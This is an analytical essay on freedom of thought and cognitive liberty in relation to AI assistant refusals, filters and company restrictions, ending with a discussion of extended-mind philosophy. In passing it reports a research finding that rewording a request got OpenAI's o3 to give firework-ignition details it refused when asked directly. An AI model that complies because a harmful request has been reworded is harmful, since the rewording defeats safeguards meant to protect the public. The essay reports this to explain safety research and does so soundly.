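# Freedom of Thought, Cognitive Liberty and Restrictions on AI Assistants

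## What is the dispute about?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer questions, draft text and work through problems in conversation. People use them to look things up, and also to try out an argument, weigh a decision or find words for something that troubles them. Their developers train them to decline some requests, and governments can demand further limits. Human rights law protects freedom of thought more strongly than most other freedoms. If people now do part of their thinking with an assistant, the question is whether a refusal limits their thinking or only withholds a service.

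One view is that a refusal from ChatGPT does not affect the user's mind, since they can still think whatever they like and take the question to a friend, a library or a rival assistant. Caroline De Cock, a policy consultant, disagrees in Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*. She writes that a conversation with a chatbot is private and resembles bouncing ideas off a friend or jotting thoughts in a notebook, so a company that closes off topics there narrows what the user can explore. Her two comparisons support different conclusions. A friend can decline to discuss something without restricting anyone's freedom of thought, but a notebook that blocked certain words would look much more like an interference with the writer's thinking. Whether a refusal interferes with thought therefore depends largely on which of the two an assistant resembles, and it plausibly resembles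 each some of the time.

Critics of broad restrictions usually accept that AI assistants need some limits. A 2024 TIME essay called generative AI a potential "exoskeleton of the mind" and warned that vague guardrails would stunt human reasoning, but it accepted that an assistant should not hand out blueprints for chemical or biological weapons. In one of its examples, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both called the comedian Lenny Bruce groundbreaking but declined to show any of the material that made him so. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, who studies free speech at Vanderbilt University, argues in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025) that as more people get their information through chatbots, heavy restriction narrows the range of perspectives they meet.

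Freedom of thought is also an argument for constraining the companies. *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) begins with dating apps that suggest conversation openers and e-mail programs that finish users' sentences. Radsch sees such systems as part of an emerging infrastructure of cognitive control, shaped by market concentration and surveillance-based business models, and wants firm legal limits on it. For anyone who shares that worry, the answers an assistant gives deserve at least as much scrutiny as the ones it withholds.

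### Freedom of thought, cognitive liberty and the extended mind

Freedom of thought is the right to think, form beliefs and reach decisions without coercion, punishment or improper manipulation. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects it. However, *Think Again* (2025), from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR), points out that international law has never defined "thought". Lawyers distinguish the *forum internum*, the inner sphere of thought, conscience and opinion, from the *forum externum*, the outward expression or practice of thought and belief.

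The right is absolute in the inner sphere, so no public interest can justify interfering with it, not even a national emergency. Expression is a qualified right, meaning that a state may limit it if the limit has a basis in law, serves a permitted aim such as public safety, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim.

If a refusal ordered by a state interferes with thought itself, the state cannot justify it by the harm it prevents, even if the user asked for help making a weapon. The ordinary balancing test applies if the refusal restricts only expression or access to information, and the state must then show that the limit is proportionate. A message typed to an assistant is hard to classify because it can be both a step in someone's thinking and an act of expression. ODIHR describes thought as an activity that develops in contact with other people and with information, and it describes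 thought and expression as influencing each other.

Human rights treaties bind states, but most refusals come from companies. Anyone who invokes the right against a refusal therefore has to explain what the state did, or what it failed to do under its positive obligation (the duty to act to secure a right, beyond not violating it).

Cognitive liberty is a proposed right to control one's own mental processes, including how to change them. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, writing for Microsoft (2023), divided it into a right to use technologies that change our brains and a right against unwanted interference with mental privacy and freedom of thought. Users who resent an assistant's refusals will appeal to the first right, but they will have to argue that a chatbot is a technology that changes our brains. The second right is the one they will invoke if they resent being steered by the assistant.

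The extended mind thesis in philosophy holds that a tool outside the head can be part of a person's mind if it plays the right role in their thinking. If an assistant ever qualifies, its refusal to help starts to look like an obstruction of the user's own reasoning rather than just a denial of service. Carter (2020), in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, applies the thesis to freedom of thought and argues that handing more mental work to devices opens up radically new ways of manipulating thought. Carter's subject is manipulation, and whether withholding help could also interfere with freedom of thought is a separate question. Stronge (2026), in *The ethics of extension*, asks who should own and control such tools if they are part of our cognitive equipment.

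### How companies and states restrict an assistant

The bluntest restriction is a trained refusal, in which the company that makes a model trains it to decline certain requests on its own. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) says OpenAI long trained its models to judge the user's intent and then either comply in full or refuse outright. Under this method, a model's response could depend on how a request was worded. In one test, the researchers used two wordings to ask OpenAI's o3 model for the same electrical details of igniting a firework composition from a distance. It answered the more technical wording in full and refused the more direct one.

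OpenAI's newer method, which it built into GPT-5, produces partial answers as well as refusals. It grades what the model writes, where the old method had turned on what the user seemed to want. In one stage of training each response receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous answer (*s* = 0) receives no reward, however useful it is, and a safe but empty answer receives little. A model that cannot safely do what the user asked can still score well, because helpfulness includes offering constructive alternatives and explaining a refusal well. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows. The policy rules out answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a question about how car thieves operate gets a broad overview of well-known methods without usable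 instructions.

OpenAI calls this *safe completion*, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. The user gets more from a softened answer than from a flat refusal, but may not realise that anything is missing, which a flat refusal would make obvious. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its model should behave, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to make clear where it is holding back, though it need not give its reasons.

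Filters are programs separate from the model that read a user's message, or the model's answer, and can stop it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes classifiers that check both in real time and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are not meant to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, though they may do so by accident. Filtering is difficult because the same topic can include both dangerous help and legitimate discussion. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter for users' questions, therefore starts from a written specification that lists both the behaviour to block and the related uses to allow, including journalism, historical discussion and support for victims. A filter that had learned only what to block would tend to stop these uses too.

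Some responses redirect the user to a help line. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, the assistant should respond to a mention of suicide with crisis contacts and a sympathetic conversation, and should never change the subject or quit. A more restrictive product may offer the help line instead of a conversation.

Age checks determine which version of an assistant a person gets. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a system that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to its under-18 version, which takes extra care with self-harm, sexualized roleplay, dangerous activities and several other subjects. Adults can verify their age to leave this version, but some will presumably use it for a while first.

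The developer sets most of these limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users and client businesses can change. OpenAI says it imposes hard rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who will use its models. This resembles the necessity test for restricting a qualified right, except that OpenAI both sets the test and judges whether its own rules meet it.

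Many people use a model through another firm's product, such as a shop's help desk or a tutoring app. Anthropic calls such a firm an operator, while OpenAI calls it a developer. The firm can restrict the assistant further with standing instructions. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers do not take its remarks as a forecast of delays. The firm can also add its own filter or age check. It cannot switch off the hard rules, and Anthropic also reserves a few protections for users. By default, Claude should always be willing to say what it cannot help with, so the person can look elsewhere, and should always point to emergency services when a life is at risk.

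A state can require any of these restrictions by law, whether a refusal on a given subject, a filter or an age check. OpenAI instructs its models to operate within applicable local law, subject to its own red-line principles. Where the law requires an omission that OpenAI's own rules would not, the model must disclose in every affected response what type of information is missing and why. States can also act less visibly. The essay in TIME warned that regulators' attention to harm would give companies a strong incentive to define harm broadly. If a company writes a refusal for that reason, it is hard to say whether the restriction is the company's or the state's.

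### Four requests

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different refusals in mind. Four requests, labelled A to D, cover a good part of the range.

Request A comes from a student who wants the strongest case for a view that most people find repugnant. The student may want to refute the view, may want to understand how anyone ever held it, or may be half inclined to believe it. The student isn't asking for instructions for doing harm. Company rules already treat similar requests differently. For example, OpenAI wants its models to argue that Stalin was a good leader if asked, while acknowledging the millions who died, but to decline a request for all the reasons to put Christians into camps.

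Request B is for a satirical poem about a ruler whose state punishes criticism. The user might live under that ruler or in another country, and might publish the poem or keep it private. The developer may have no objection of its own to the poem, but the state puts pressure on it to refuse, either through the law or because the developer wants to keep doing business there.

In request C, a person in distress wants to talk through thoughts of suicide and has not asked for a method. They may be unable to tell anyone they know, and talking may be how they work out what they think. Any danger is to the person asking. The response they get will depend on the product as well as the model. Askell and Carlsmith would have Claude follow a business's instruction to avoid emotionally difficult topics, provided Claude still refers a person at risk to emergency services.

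Request D is for working instructions for a biological weapon. Both companies prohibit this help outright. They fear what is usually called uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an assistant compared with other available means. The person asking may be a vaccine researcher, a novelist or just curious, and an assistant usually can't check. The same instructions would serve someone who only wants to understand how such a weapon works and someone who wants to build one.

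## What does the absolute right to freedom of thought protect?

Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion". Early drafts covered only conscience and religion. The delegates added "thought" because they also wanted to protect political, scientific and philosophical views. *The right to freedom of thought* (O'Callaghan, Cronin et al., 2023) recounts a further reason from René Cassin of France, who argued that a state could wear away inner freedom indirectly, by requiring people to profess beliefs they did not hold.

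The Declaration is not a treaty, and its Article 29 allows limits on all the rights in it. The absolute protection comes from Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. Paragraph 1 protects thought, conscience and religion, including the freedom to manifest a religion or belief in worship, observance, practice and teaching. Paragraph 2 forbids coercion that would impair anyone's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. Paragraph 3 lets a state limit only the "freedom to manifest one's religion or beliefs", and only if the limits have a basis in law and are necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the fundamental rights of others.

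Paragraph 3 does not mention thought, so a state that wants to restrict thinking has no clause to rely on. This is an argument from silence, but O'Callaghan and colleagues find support for it in the drafting records and describe it as the dominant view among scholars. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, takes the same position in *General comment No. 22* (1993). It wrote that Article 18 covers "freedom of thought on all matters" and, in a passage that ODIHR quotes, "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on thought and conscience. The Committee's general comments are not binding but carry a good deal of weight.

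The Covenant lets states suspend, or "derogate from", many of their obligations in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Article 18 is one of the few articles they cannot suspend, along with those on the right to life, torture and slavery. But a right that cannot be suspended is not necessarily absolute. Article 18 also covers the freedom to manifest a religion, which states may limit to protect public health or safety even without an emergency. Freedom of thought is absolute because states may neither suspend nor limit it.

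Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights follows nearly the same pattern, and its second paragraph also allows limits only on the manifestation of religion or beliefs. But Article 15 of the Convention does not include Article 9 among the rights that a state must keep even in wartime, so on paper a European government could suspend freedom of thought in an emergency. This gap probably matters little, because Article 15 also forbids emergency measures that break a state's other treaty obligations, including those under the Covenant.

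The *forum internum* also includes the right to hold opinions without interference, in Article 19(1) of the Covenant. As with thought, the Covenant allows no limits on holding opinions. The limits in Article 19(3) apply only to the freedom of expression in Article 19(2). The derogation clause does not list Article 19(1) among the rights that states may never suspend, but the Committee held in its General comment No. 34 (2011) that no emergency could make it necessary to suspend freedom of opinion. ODIHR treats an opinion as one of the provisional results of thinking. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, doubt that a sharper boundary between thought and opinion is needed, since both receive the same level of protection.

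The boundary between thought and expression matters far more. Article 18 protects the manifestation of religion and belief but not of thought, so a thought that someone puts into words falls under the qualified right to freedom of expression.

### Shaheed's four attributes

None of these texts explains what would count as a violation. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first full attempt within the UN to work that out. Ahmed Shaheed wrote it as Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert who reports to the UN but cannot make law. The report proposes four "possible" attributes of the right.

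The first is the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts. It has the clearest authority, because General comment No. 22 states that no one can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. Its scope is less clear. Courts routinely make witnesses say what they remember, and in *Wanner v. Germany* (2018) the European Court of Human Rights treated a witness's duty to testify as an issue of freedom of expression, which a state may limit. Ligthart and colleagues warn against assuming that the absolute right covers mental privacy in general. The rights to privacy and expression already give mental privacy qualified protection, and in their view anyone who wants to make that protection absolute needs a compelling justification.

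Shaheed's second attribute of the right is freedom from punishment for one's thoughts, which he calls widely accepted. It covers beliefs, desires, fantasies and intentions that a person has not carried out. A state can violate it even by punishing someone for a thought they never had. The hard cases involve laws that punish an act because of the thought it seems to reveal. As many as 21 countries still criminalised apostasy in 2020, and in 12 of them it was a capital offence. Shaheed also objects to counter-terrorism laws that let some states prosecute people for opening online material that might be useful to a terrorist. A prosecutor can reply that opening a file is conduct, but the reader may only have been curious.

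The third attribute is protection from the impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. People change each other's minds all the time and hardly anyone wants to outlaw argument, so the difficulty lies in the word "impermissible". Shaheed distinguishes coercion, modification and manipulation:

- Coercion works through force or threats. The Human Rights Committee counts threats of violence or criminal penalties, and also restrictions on access to education, medical care or employment. The Covenant's drafters did not want the term to cover moral or intellectual persuasion.
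- Modification changes brain chemistry or function directly, for instance with drugs or electrical stimulation, without the person's free and informed consent.
- Manipulation engages a person's ordinary psychological processes and takes control of them, which makes it the hardest to tell apart from persuasion.

For doubtful cases, Shaheed suggests looking at consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. Consent must be free and informed, though it can be tacit. Concealment depends on whether a reasonable person would be aware of the intended influence. Unequal power becomes a concern when the stronger party uses it to promote one narrative to the exclusion of others. Some commentators think harm separates manipulation from acceptable influence, while others think it only makes manipulation worse. On the second view, influence that undermines someone's rational decision-making may violate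 the right even if it leads them to a good result.

The weight of each factor depends on the relationship. Shaheed would focus mainly on power when digital filtering shapes what children think, but might require harm before faulting a parent. He also asks whether an online service tells users when and why it removed or displayed something, and whether they can easily change or appeal the decision. One could ask the same questions about an assistant that refuses a request, although he designed them for cases of influence and a refusal may not influence the user's thoughts. Keese and Leiser (2025), in *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference with the Right to Freedom*, propose a similar test for online manipulation that also considers how significant the affected thought is, how often the influence occurs and how long it lasts.

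Outside the extreme cases, these are proposals, not settled law. The nearest thing to judicial guidance is *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), which concerned a Jehovah's Witness whom Greece had convicted of proselytism. The European Court distinguished ordinary discussion of one's beliefs from violence, brainwashing and improper pressure on people in distress or need. A court could use this distinction to judge a cult that preys on bereaved people, but would get very little help from it in a case about a recommendation system or a chatbot.

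The fourth attribute, an enabling environment for free thought, is the most tentative. It would be a positive obligation, and Shaheed concedes that nobody is sure what it would require. He cites a former European Court judge who argued that people who lack necessary information cannot think freely, and a UN committee that wants states to promote internet access for people with disabilities, partly for the sake of their freedom of thought. In *Toktakunov v. Kyrgyzstan* (2011), the Human Rights Committee referred to a "right to freedom of thought and expression" when it upheld a request for official death penalty statistics. That wording is closer to the American Convention on Human Rights, which combines the two freedoms in one article, than to the Covenant, so it is weak support for a new duty under Article 18.

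Some of the people Shaheed consulted opposed giving states a legal duty to create good conditions for thinking. A government could use such a duty to justify propaganda, re-education and control over the channels of information. This attribute also offers only limited support for a right to an AI assistant. Ligthart and colleagues describe only the negative side of the right, the duty not to interfere, as absolute. Even if courts accepted a positive obligation to support free thought, competing interests might still limit what a state has to provide.

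### Why there are so few cases

Judges have rarely ruled on any of this, either because few cases raised it or because they avoided it. Although more than a hundred national constitutions recognise freedom of thought in some form, the Human Rights Committee has considered it in at most one case, by Shaheed's count. In that case, *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), South Korea had kept a prisoner in solitary confinement for thirteen years under an "ideology conversion system", which pressed inmates to renounce communist beliefs. The Committee found violations of Articles 18(1) and 19(1), each read together with the ban on discrimination. In two other cases, it found a violation of freedom of expression and decided that it did not need to consider freedom of thought.

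The European Court has applied the right just as sparingly. In *Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999), Catalan police had taken members of a suspected sect to a hotel, where they spent about ten days under guard for "deprogramming". This was a clear attempt to change what people think against their will, but the Court ruled only that the detention was unlawful and did not decide whether it also violated freedom of thought.

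O'Callaghan and colleagues offer two explanations for this neglect. One is that lawyers have seen the right as more symbolic than practical, partly because nobody can observe a violation inside someone's head. The other is that related rights usually cover the same cases. Lawyers can challenge a forced confession under the ban on torture or the right to a fair trial, a seized diary under the right to privacy, and a banned book under freedom of expression. These rights have decades of case law behind them, so lawyers have good reason to rely on them. As a result, courts set few precedents on freedom of thought, which gives lawyers even less reason to invoke it.

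Scholars have recently paid much more attention to the right to freedom of thought. *The Cambridge Handbook of the Right to Freedom of Thought* (O'Callaghan and Shiner, 2025) brings together studies of eighteen jurisdictions, but still introduces freedom of thought as a right whose scope, content and application few people understand.

### Strength against scope

An absolute right can't be balanced against other interests, so its effect depends on what it covers. A narrow right seldom helps anybody, but a broad one forbids much that most people accept. Malcolm Evans, a scholar of religious liberty, warned that a broad reading of "thought" might prohibit advertising outright.

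Compulsory psychiatric treatment is the test case in Ligthart and colleagues' article. In the United Kingdom, doctors can require some patients living at home to take antipsychotic medication for months, in part to change delusional beliefs. If a delusion is a thought and the right is absolute, this treatment is unlawful however ill the patient is. Yet the Human Rights Committee accepts compulsory treatment as a last resort, where it is necessary and proportionate to prevent serious harm. The Committee also holds that freedom of thought extends to all matters and permits no limitations. It is hard to see how it can hold both positions unless such treatment somehow does not interfere with thought.

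One solution is to narrow the meaning of "thought". Ligthart (2025), in *What is thought, or what should it be?*, defends a "moderate" view on which the right primarily covers thoughts that have a major impact on how a person lives, such as political and philosophical convictions. He relies on the drafters' reasons for adding thought to Article 18, and on several judgments in which the European Court held that Article 9 protects only views that attain "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". A preference for tea over coffee would not qualify. Earlier European decisions were sometimes broader. The former European Commission of Human Rights once accepted that a couple's wish to give their daughter a particular first name was a "thought".

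Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar who has done much to revive the right, replies that the Court developed its formula for outward manifestations of belief. Strictness makes sense there because a protected manifestation can exempt someone from a general legal duty such as military service. An unexpressed thought exempts no one from anything and rarely affects anyone else, so Bublitz would protect a much wider range of thoughts. Ligthart answers that Article 9 doesn't protect outward manifestations of thought, so when the Court applies its formula to "freedom of thought" it can only mean inner thought. This is a persuasive reading of the words, but he admits that the Court has never applied the formula in a case about inner thought. The formula may not be a considered ruling on that question, because judges have repeated it from one religious dispute to the next and none of those disputes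 raised it.

Bublitz would narrow the right at a different point, by asking how serious the interference was. Ligthart is open to this too. Ligthart and van de Pol (2025), in *Freedom of thought*, suggest three factors for deciding when a case deserves absolute protection and when the qualified protection of private life is enough:

- the mental effects of the interference and the method of producing them;
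- the vulnerability of the victim;
- the context in which the interference takes place.

The model is the European Convention's absolute ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, which applies only to treatment that reaches a "minimum level of severity". Milder treatment may still violate the right to private life, but a state can try to justify it.

*The Right to Mental Privacy* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2025) considers similar factors for technology that reads information from the brain. Its clearest case for absolute protection is protection against the hacking of a brain-computer interface, which takes a thought directly from a person who has expressed nothing and cannot control the disclosure. Whether the same information should be protected can also depend on context. An applicant for a gun licence may reasonably have to disclose their emotions and intentions, but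 most legal systems would not force a defendant in a criminal trial to do the same. The paper deliberately leaves out the purpose of the interference, though courts consider it in torture cases, because weighing the purpose would reintroduce proportionality.

A severity threshold keeps the right absolute in form, but it gives judges much of the discretion that an absolute right was supposed to deny them, since they must decide whether an interference was severe enough to count. Excluding the purpose of the interference from that decision reduces the problem, because a state could not then defend an interference as less severe by pointing to the good it did. However, the factors for judging severity come from work on extracting or changing what is in someone's mind, mostly in criminal justice, and do not transfer easily to cases where someone withholds help.

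Other scholars would allow exceptions openly. Bublitz has proposed permitting interference with people who cannot decide for themselves, if it aims to restore their ability to think, serves their best interests, is the least invasive means and does not try to instil moral or political values. This would allow some psychiatric treatment but not the reading of suspects' memories to solve crimes. The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones goes further and can imagine a judge granting a warrant for a mental search. *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025) suggests a few implied limitations on some elements of the right, provided they do not impair its essence.

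Bublitz still calls the right absolute. Nasseri's *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human* reports a lecture in which Bublitz argued that the apparent counterexamples mostly fall outside the right's core. For instance, a duty to testify requires a witness to remember something but does not directly interfere with the inner domain of thought. Treatment for severe psychosis may restore the conditions for thinking freely. Hengameh Saberi, who commented on the lecture, largely agreed with his history of the right but doubted that the label "absolute" would by itself secure much protection in practice. Her doubt seems fair, because if the hard cases all fall outside the core, calling the right absolute does not settle any of them.

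For people who think by talking, the most important question is whether the right covers speech. Some scholars would extend absolute protection to expressions of thought. Shaheed acknowledges that restricting what people can say may stifle the development of their thoughts, but he worries that this extension would stretch the right too far and change the conditional nature of freedom of expression. O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that if listeners have an absolute right against improper influence, that right must prevail in every conflict with a speaker. A right meant to protect thinking could then chill the speech that thinking depends on.

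### Freedom of thought in American law

The US Constitution does not mention freedom of thought. American courts have drawn it mainly from the First Amendment's protection of speech, and the leading cases involve sexual material. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of film, and Georgia convicted him of possessing obscene matter. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The state had claimed a right to protect the man's mind from the effects of obscenity, and the Court held that a government has no power to control what people think in the privacy of their homes.

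The Court kept this principle narrow. Two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, it held that the right to possess obscene material at home does not give anyone a right to sell it. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban private possession of child pornography, because Ohio was trying to protect the children the industry exploits, not to regulate the viewer's mind.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court tested that reasoning in a case where no child had taken part. Congress had banned sexual images that appeared to show minors, even computer-generated ones, and the government argued that they might whet abusers' appetites. The Court struck down the ban, holding that speech cannot be prohibited merely because it tends to encourage crime at some indefinite future time. It described the right to think as "the beginning of freedom". The government's purpose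 therefore matters a great deal in American law, though it is the one factor that Ligthart and colleagues exclude from their threshold. Courts are likely to strike down a restriction that aims to control minds, but they may uphold one that aims to prevent a concrete harm, even if it also narrows what people can see or read.

In *Doe v. City of Lafayette* (2004), a federal appeals court had to decide whether a city had punished a man for his thoughts or for his conduct. Doe, who had convictions for sexual offences against children, drove to a park in Indiana, watched some young people, had sexual thoughts about them and left without approaching anyone. He told his psychologist, the police found out, and the city banned him from all its parks. A panel of three judges first ruled that the city had punished him for pure thought. The full court disagreed, reasoning that he had gone looking for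 children to satisfy his urges and had come dangerously close to acting on them. The dissenting judges replied that the city would not have objected to anything he did in the park if it had not known what he was thinking.

Blitz, an American law professor who writes on freedom of thought, thinks the right is an impermeable barrier against state interference and monitoring only at its core, and that it also has a periphery. Doe's visit to the park seems to be a peripheral case, because the city would not have banned him without knowing his thoughts but could also point to something he had done.

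## Can an AI assistant be part of its user's mind?

The law's distinction between inner thought and outward expression assumes that thinking happens inside a person. Clark and Chalmers (1998) rejected that assumption in *The extended mind*. They argued first that part of the thinking process takes place outside the head, and then that some of a person's beliefs can be stored there too.

Clark and Chalmers began with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in the imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. They then imagined a future player with a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of that player's thinking. The button does the same work, so the only reason to treat it differently is that it lies outside the skull, and whether that matters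 is the point in dispute. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had already shown that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, and not just to move it into place. Rotating a shape with the button takes about 300 milliseconds in all, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000.

Clark and Chalmers drew a general rule from this case that philosophers now call the parity principle. If part of the world does something that people would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. They had in mind a "coupled system", in which a person and an object act on each other and jointly govern what the person does. Taking the object away makes the person perform worse, just as losing part of their brain would. Clark and Chalmers held that the object has to be reliably there when the person needs it, as a pocket calculator can be.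 This was their reply to the possible objection that real thinking is whatever a person can carry everywhere.

The better-known half of the article is about beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had the belief before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. A sceptic could reply that Otto believes only that the notebook contains the address, but this adds an extra step to every explanation of his behaviour, and nobody explains Inga's behaviour by her beliefs about her own memory.

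Four features of the case made it convincing to them:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They were unsure whether the last of these is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs subliminally. They thought the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions unless someone was unusually reliant on it, skilled with it and trusting of it, but that certain files on a person's own computer might meet them.

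These conditions apply to beliefs, but thinking can extend beyond the head under less strict ones. Clark and Chalmers's examples include long multiplication on paper, a group brainstorming around a table, and a philosopher who develops her ideas as she writes. The philosopher need not endorse every sentence of her first draft for writing it to be part of her thinking. A user could therefore think partly through an assistant even if nothing in it counts as one of the user's beliefs. Whether an assistant is more like a notebook or a friend also matters less than one might expect, because Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple might hold some of the other's beliefs.

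### An assistant in place of the notebook

Constant use is the easiest condition for an assistant to meet. Some people consult one before most decisions, but using one only for code or letters may be enough. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant could hold that person's beliefs about their favourite meals. Occasional outages matter little, since Otto's notebook still counts as part of his memory when he showers without it, just as Inga keeps her beliefs while she sleeps.

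A user can easily reach an assistant on their phone, but getting the same thing back from it is harder. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) point out in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that memory features preserve a model of the user but lose the working conversation. When a long exchange approaches the system's limit, the provider either closes it or replaces the earlier part with a summary. This may not rule the assistant out as part of the user's mind, because human memory summarises too. But Clark and Chalmers hesitate to call something a belief when a person struggles to retrieve it and gets mixed results. That is probably the situation of someone who must explain the background to a project again every week, or reword a question until the assistant stops refusing it.

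The condition of automatic trust is more problematic. Assistants make mistakes, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes automatic endorsement as the main way that teams of people and AI go wrong. It concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". If automatic trust is required, users who believe whatever an assistant writes have the strongest claim that it is part of their minds, while those who check its answers lose that claim. Basing moral protection on this condition would therefore reward credulity. A defender of the thesis can reply that trust varies by subject, so someone might automatically trust an assistant on spelling but never on medicine. The defender can also point out that people sometimes doubt their own memories and still have beliefs.

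The requirement of past endorsement separates stored content from new content. If a user tells an assistant to remember that a meeting is on Tuesday, the saved note is much like an entry in Otto's notebook. But when the assistant composes an answer on request, the user has never seen that answer, let alone endorsed it, and it may be different tomorrow, so it can hardly be something the user already believed. Dropping the requirement would strengthen the case for counting such answers as part of the user's mind, but it would also make it hard to exclude the contents of every reference book that a person trusts and keeps within reach.

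*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate category for tools that generate content, using drawing and writing as examples. When a writer accepts a tool's continuation of a sentence, the tool has helped form the writer's intention, which a notebook does not do. An assistant may therefore influence its user's thinking more than Otto's notebook influences his, although the assistant fits the conditions for extended belief less well.

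Otto's notebook also stays as he left it, unless someone tampers with it. Clark and Chalmers considered this possibility. They note that a surgeon could likewise interfere with Inga's brain, and that the mere possibility does not deprive her of her beliefs. They left open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped in. Providers of AI assistants, however, routinely change them. They can retrain the model, add a filter or, as Bye and Kuhlmann describe, route a sensitive message to a different model mid-conversation. By Bye and Kuhlmann's account, OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users.

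Apart from saved notes, an assistant is a poor store of its user's beliefs. There is a stronger case for treating it as part of the user's thinking process, at least if the user works through drafts and arguments with it daily.

### Coupled to a mind, or part of one?

Many philosophers reject the thesis even for Otto. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, its best-known critics, argue that it confuses being causally coupled to a mind, even continuously, with being part of it. By the same reasoning, they joke, a pencil coupled to a mathematician must think that two and two make four. They also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, unlike ink on paper, which has meaning only by convention.

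Clark replied that nobody supposes the pencil itself thinks, just as nobody supposes a single neuron does. His claim is about the whole system, and it depends on what the object does in that system as well as on the coupling. He added that people also use conventional symbols inside their heads, for example when they picture a Venn diagram.

The argument about meaning counts against an assistant, as it does against the notebook, if the model's words mean only what people have made them mean. If the words have meaning of their own, the assistant starts to look like a second thinker. Clark and Chalmers would not rule out a second thinker being part of the user's mind, but most people would find the idea strange.

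In 2004, Robert Rupert proposed an alternative, the "embedded" view, on which thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings but takes place in the organism. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that both sides accept this dependence but disagree about whether parts of the environment can literally be parts of someone's mind. Rupert's view explains the same behaviour and requires fewer changes to psychology. He also pointed out that human memory has quirks that a notebook lacks. For instance, people remember words better if they produced the words themselves.

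Defenders of the thesis answer that a creature without this quirk could still have beliefs. Some no longer look for a close likeness between the outside object and something in the head. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark's description of hybrid processes whose inner and outer parts differ greatly in nature but are deeply integrated. This description fits an assistant, which is very unlike a part of the brain. But under the parity principle, that likeness determined which objects count. Without it, the mind may include every object a person finds useful, a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat.

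One remedy is to require closer integration between the person and the tool. S. Orestis Palermos requires continuous feedback in both directions while the person performs the task, according to the summary in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024). This excludes a camera used for a single picture but admits a laptop or smartphone. An afternoon spent arguing with an assistant over a draft would plausibly meet this requirement, while one isolated question would not. But there is no agreed experimental test. Biempica (2026) observes in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* that researchers still struggle to distinguish components of cognition from background conditions that merely affect it.

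### Extending the thesis to generative AI

Clark expects the thesis to apply to AI. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, he predicts that people will routinely extend their minds with more personalised AI. He still says that outside information counts only if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. According to New Scientist, he thinks such extension is neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that people who extend themselves into online services become vulnerable if those services are unavailable.

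In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark asked whether a language model, rather than its user, could have something like an extended mind. They built Digital Andy, which combines OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications. When someone asks a question, an app finds the most relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question. The store is meant to serve as external memory for the model, as the notebook does for Otto.

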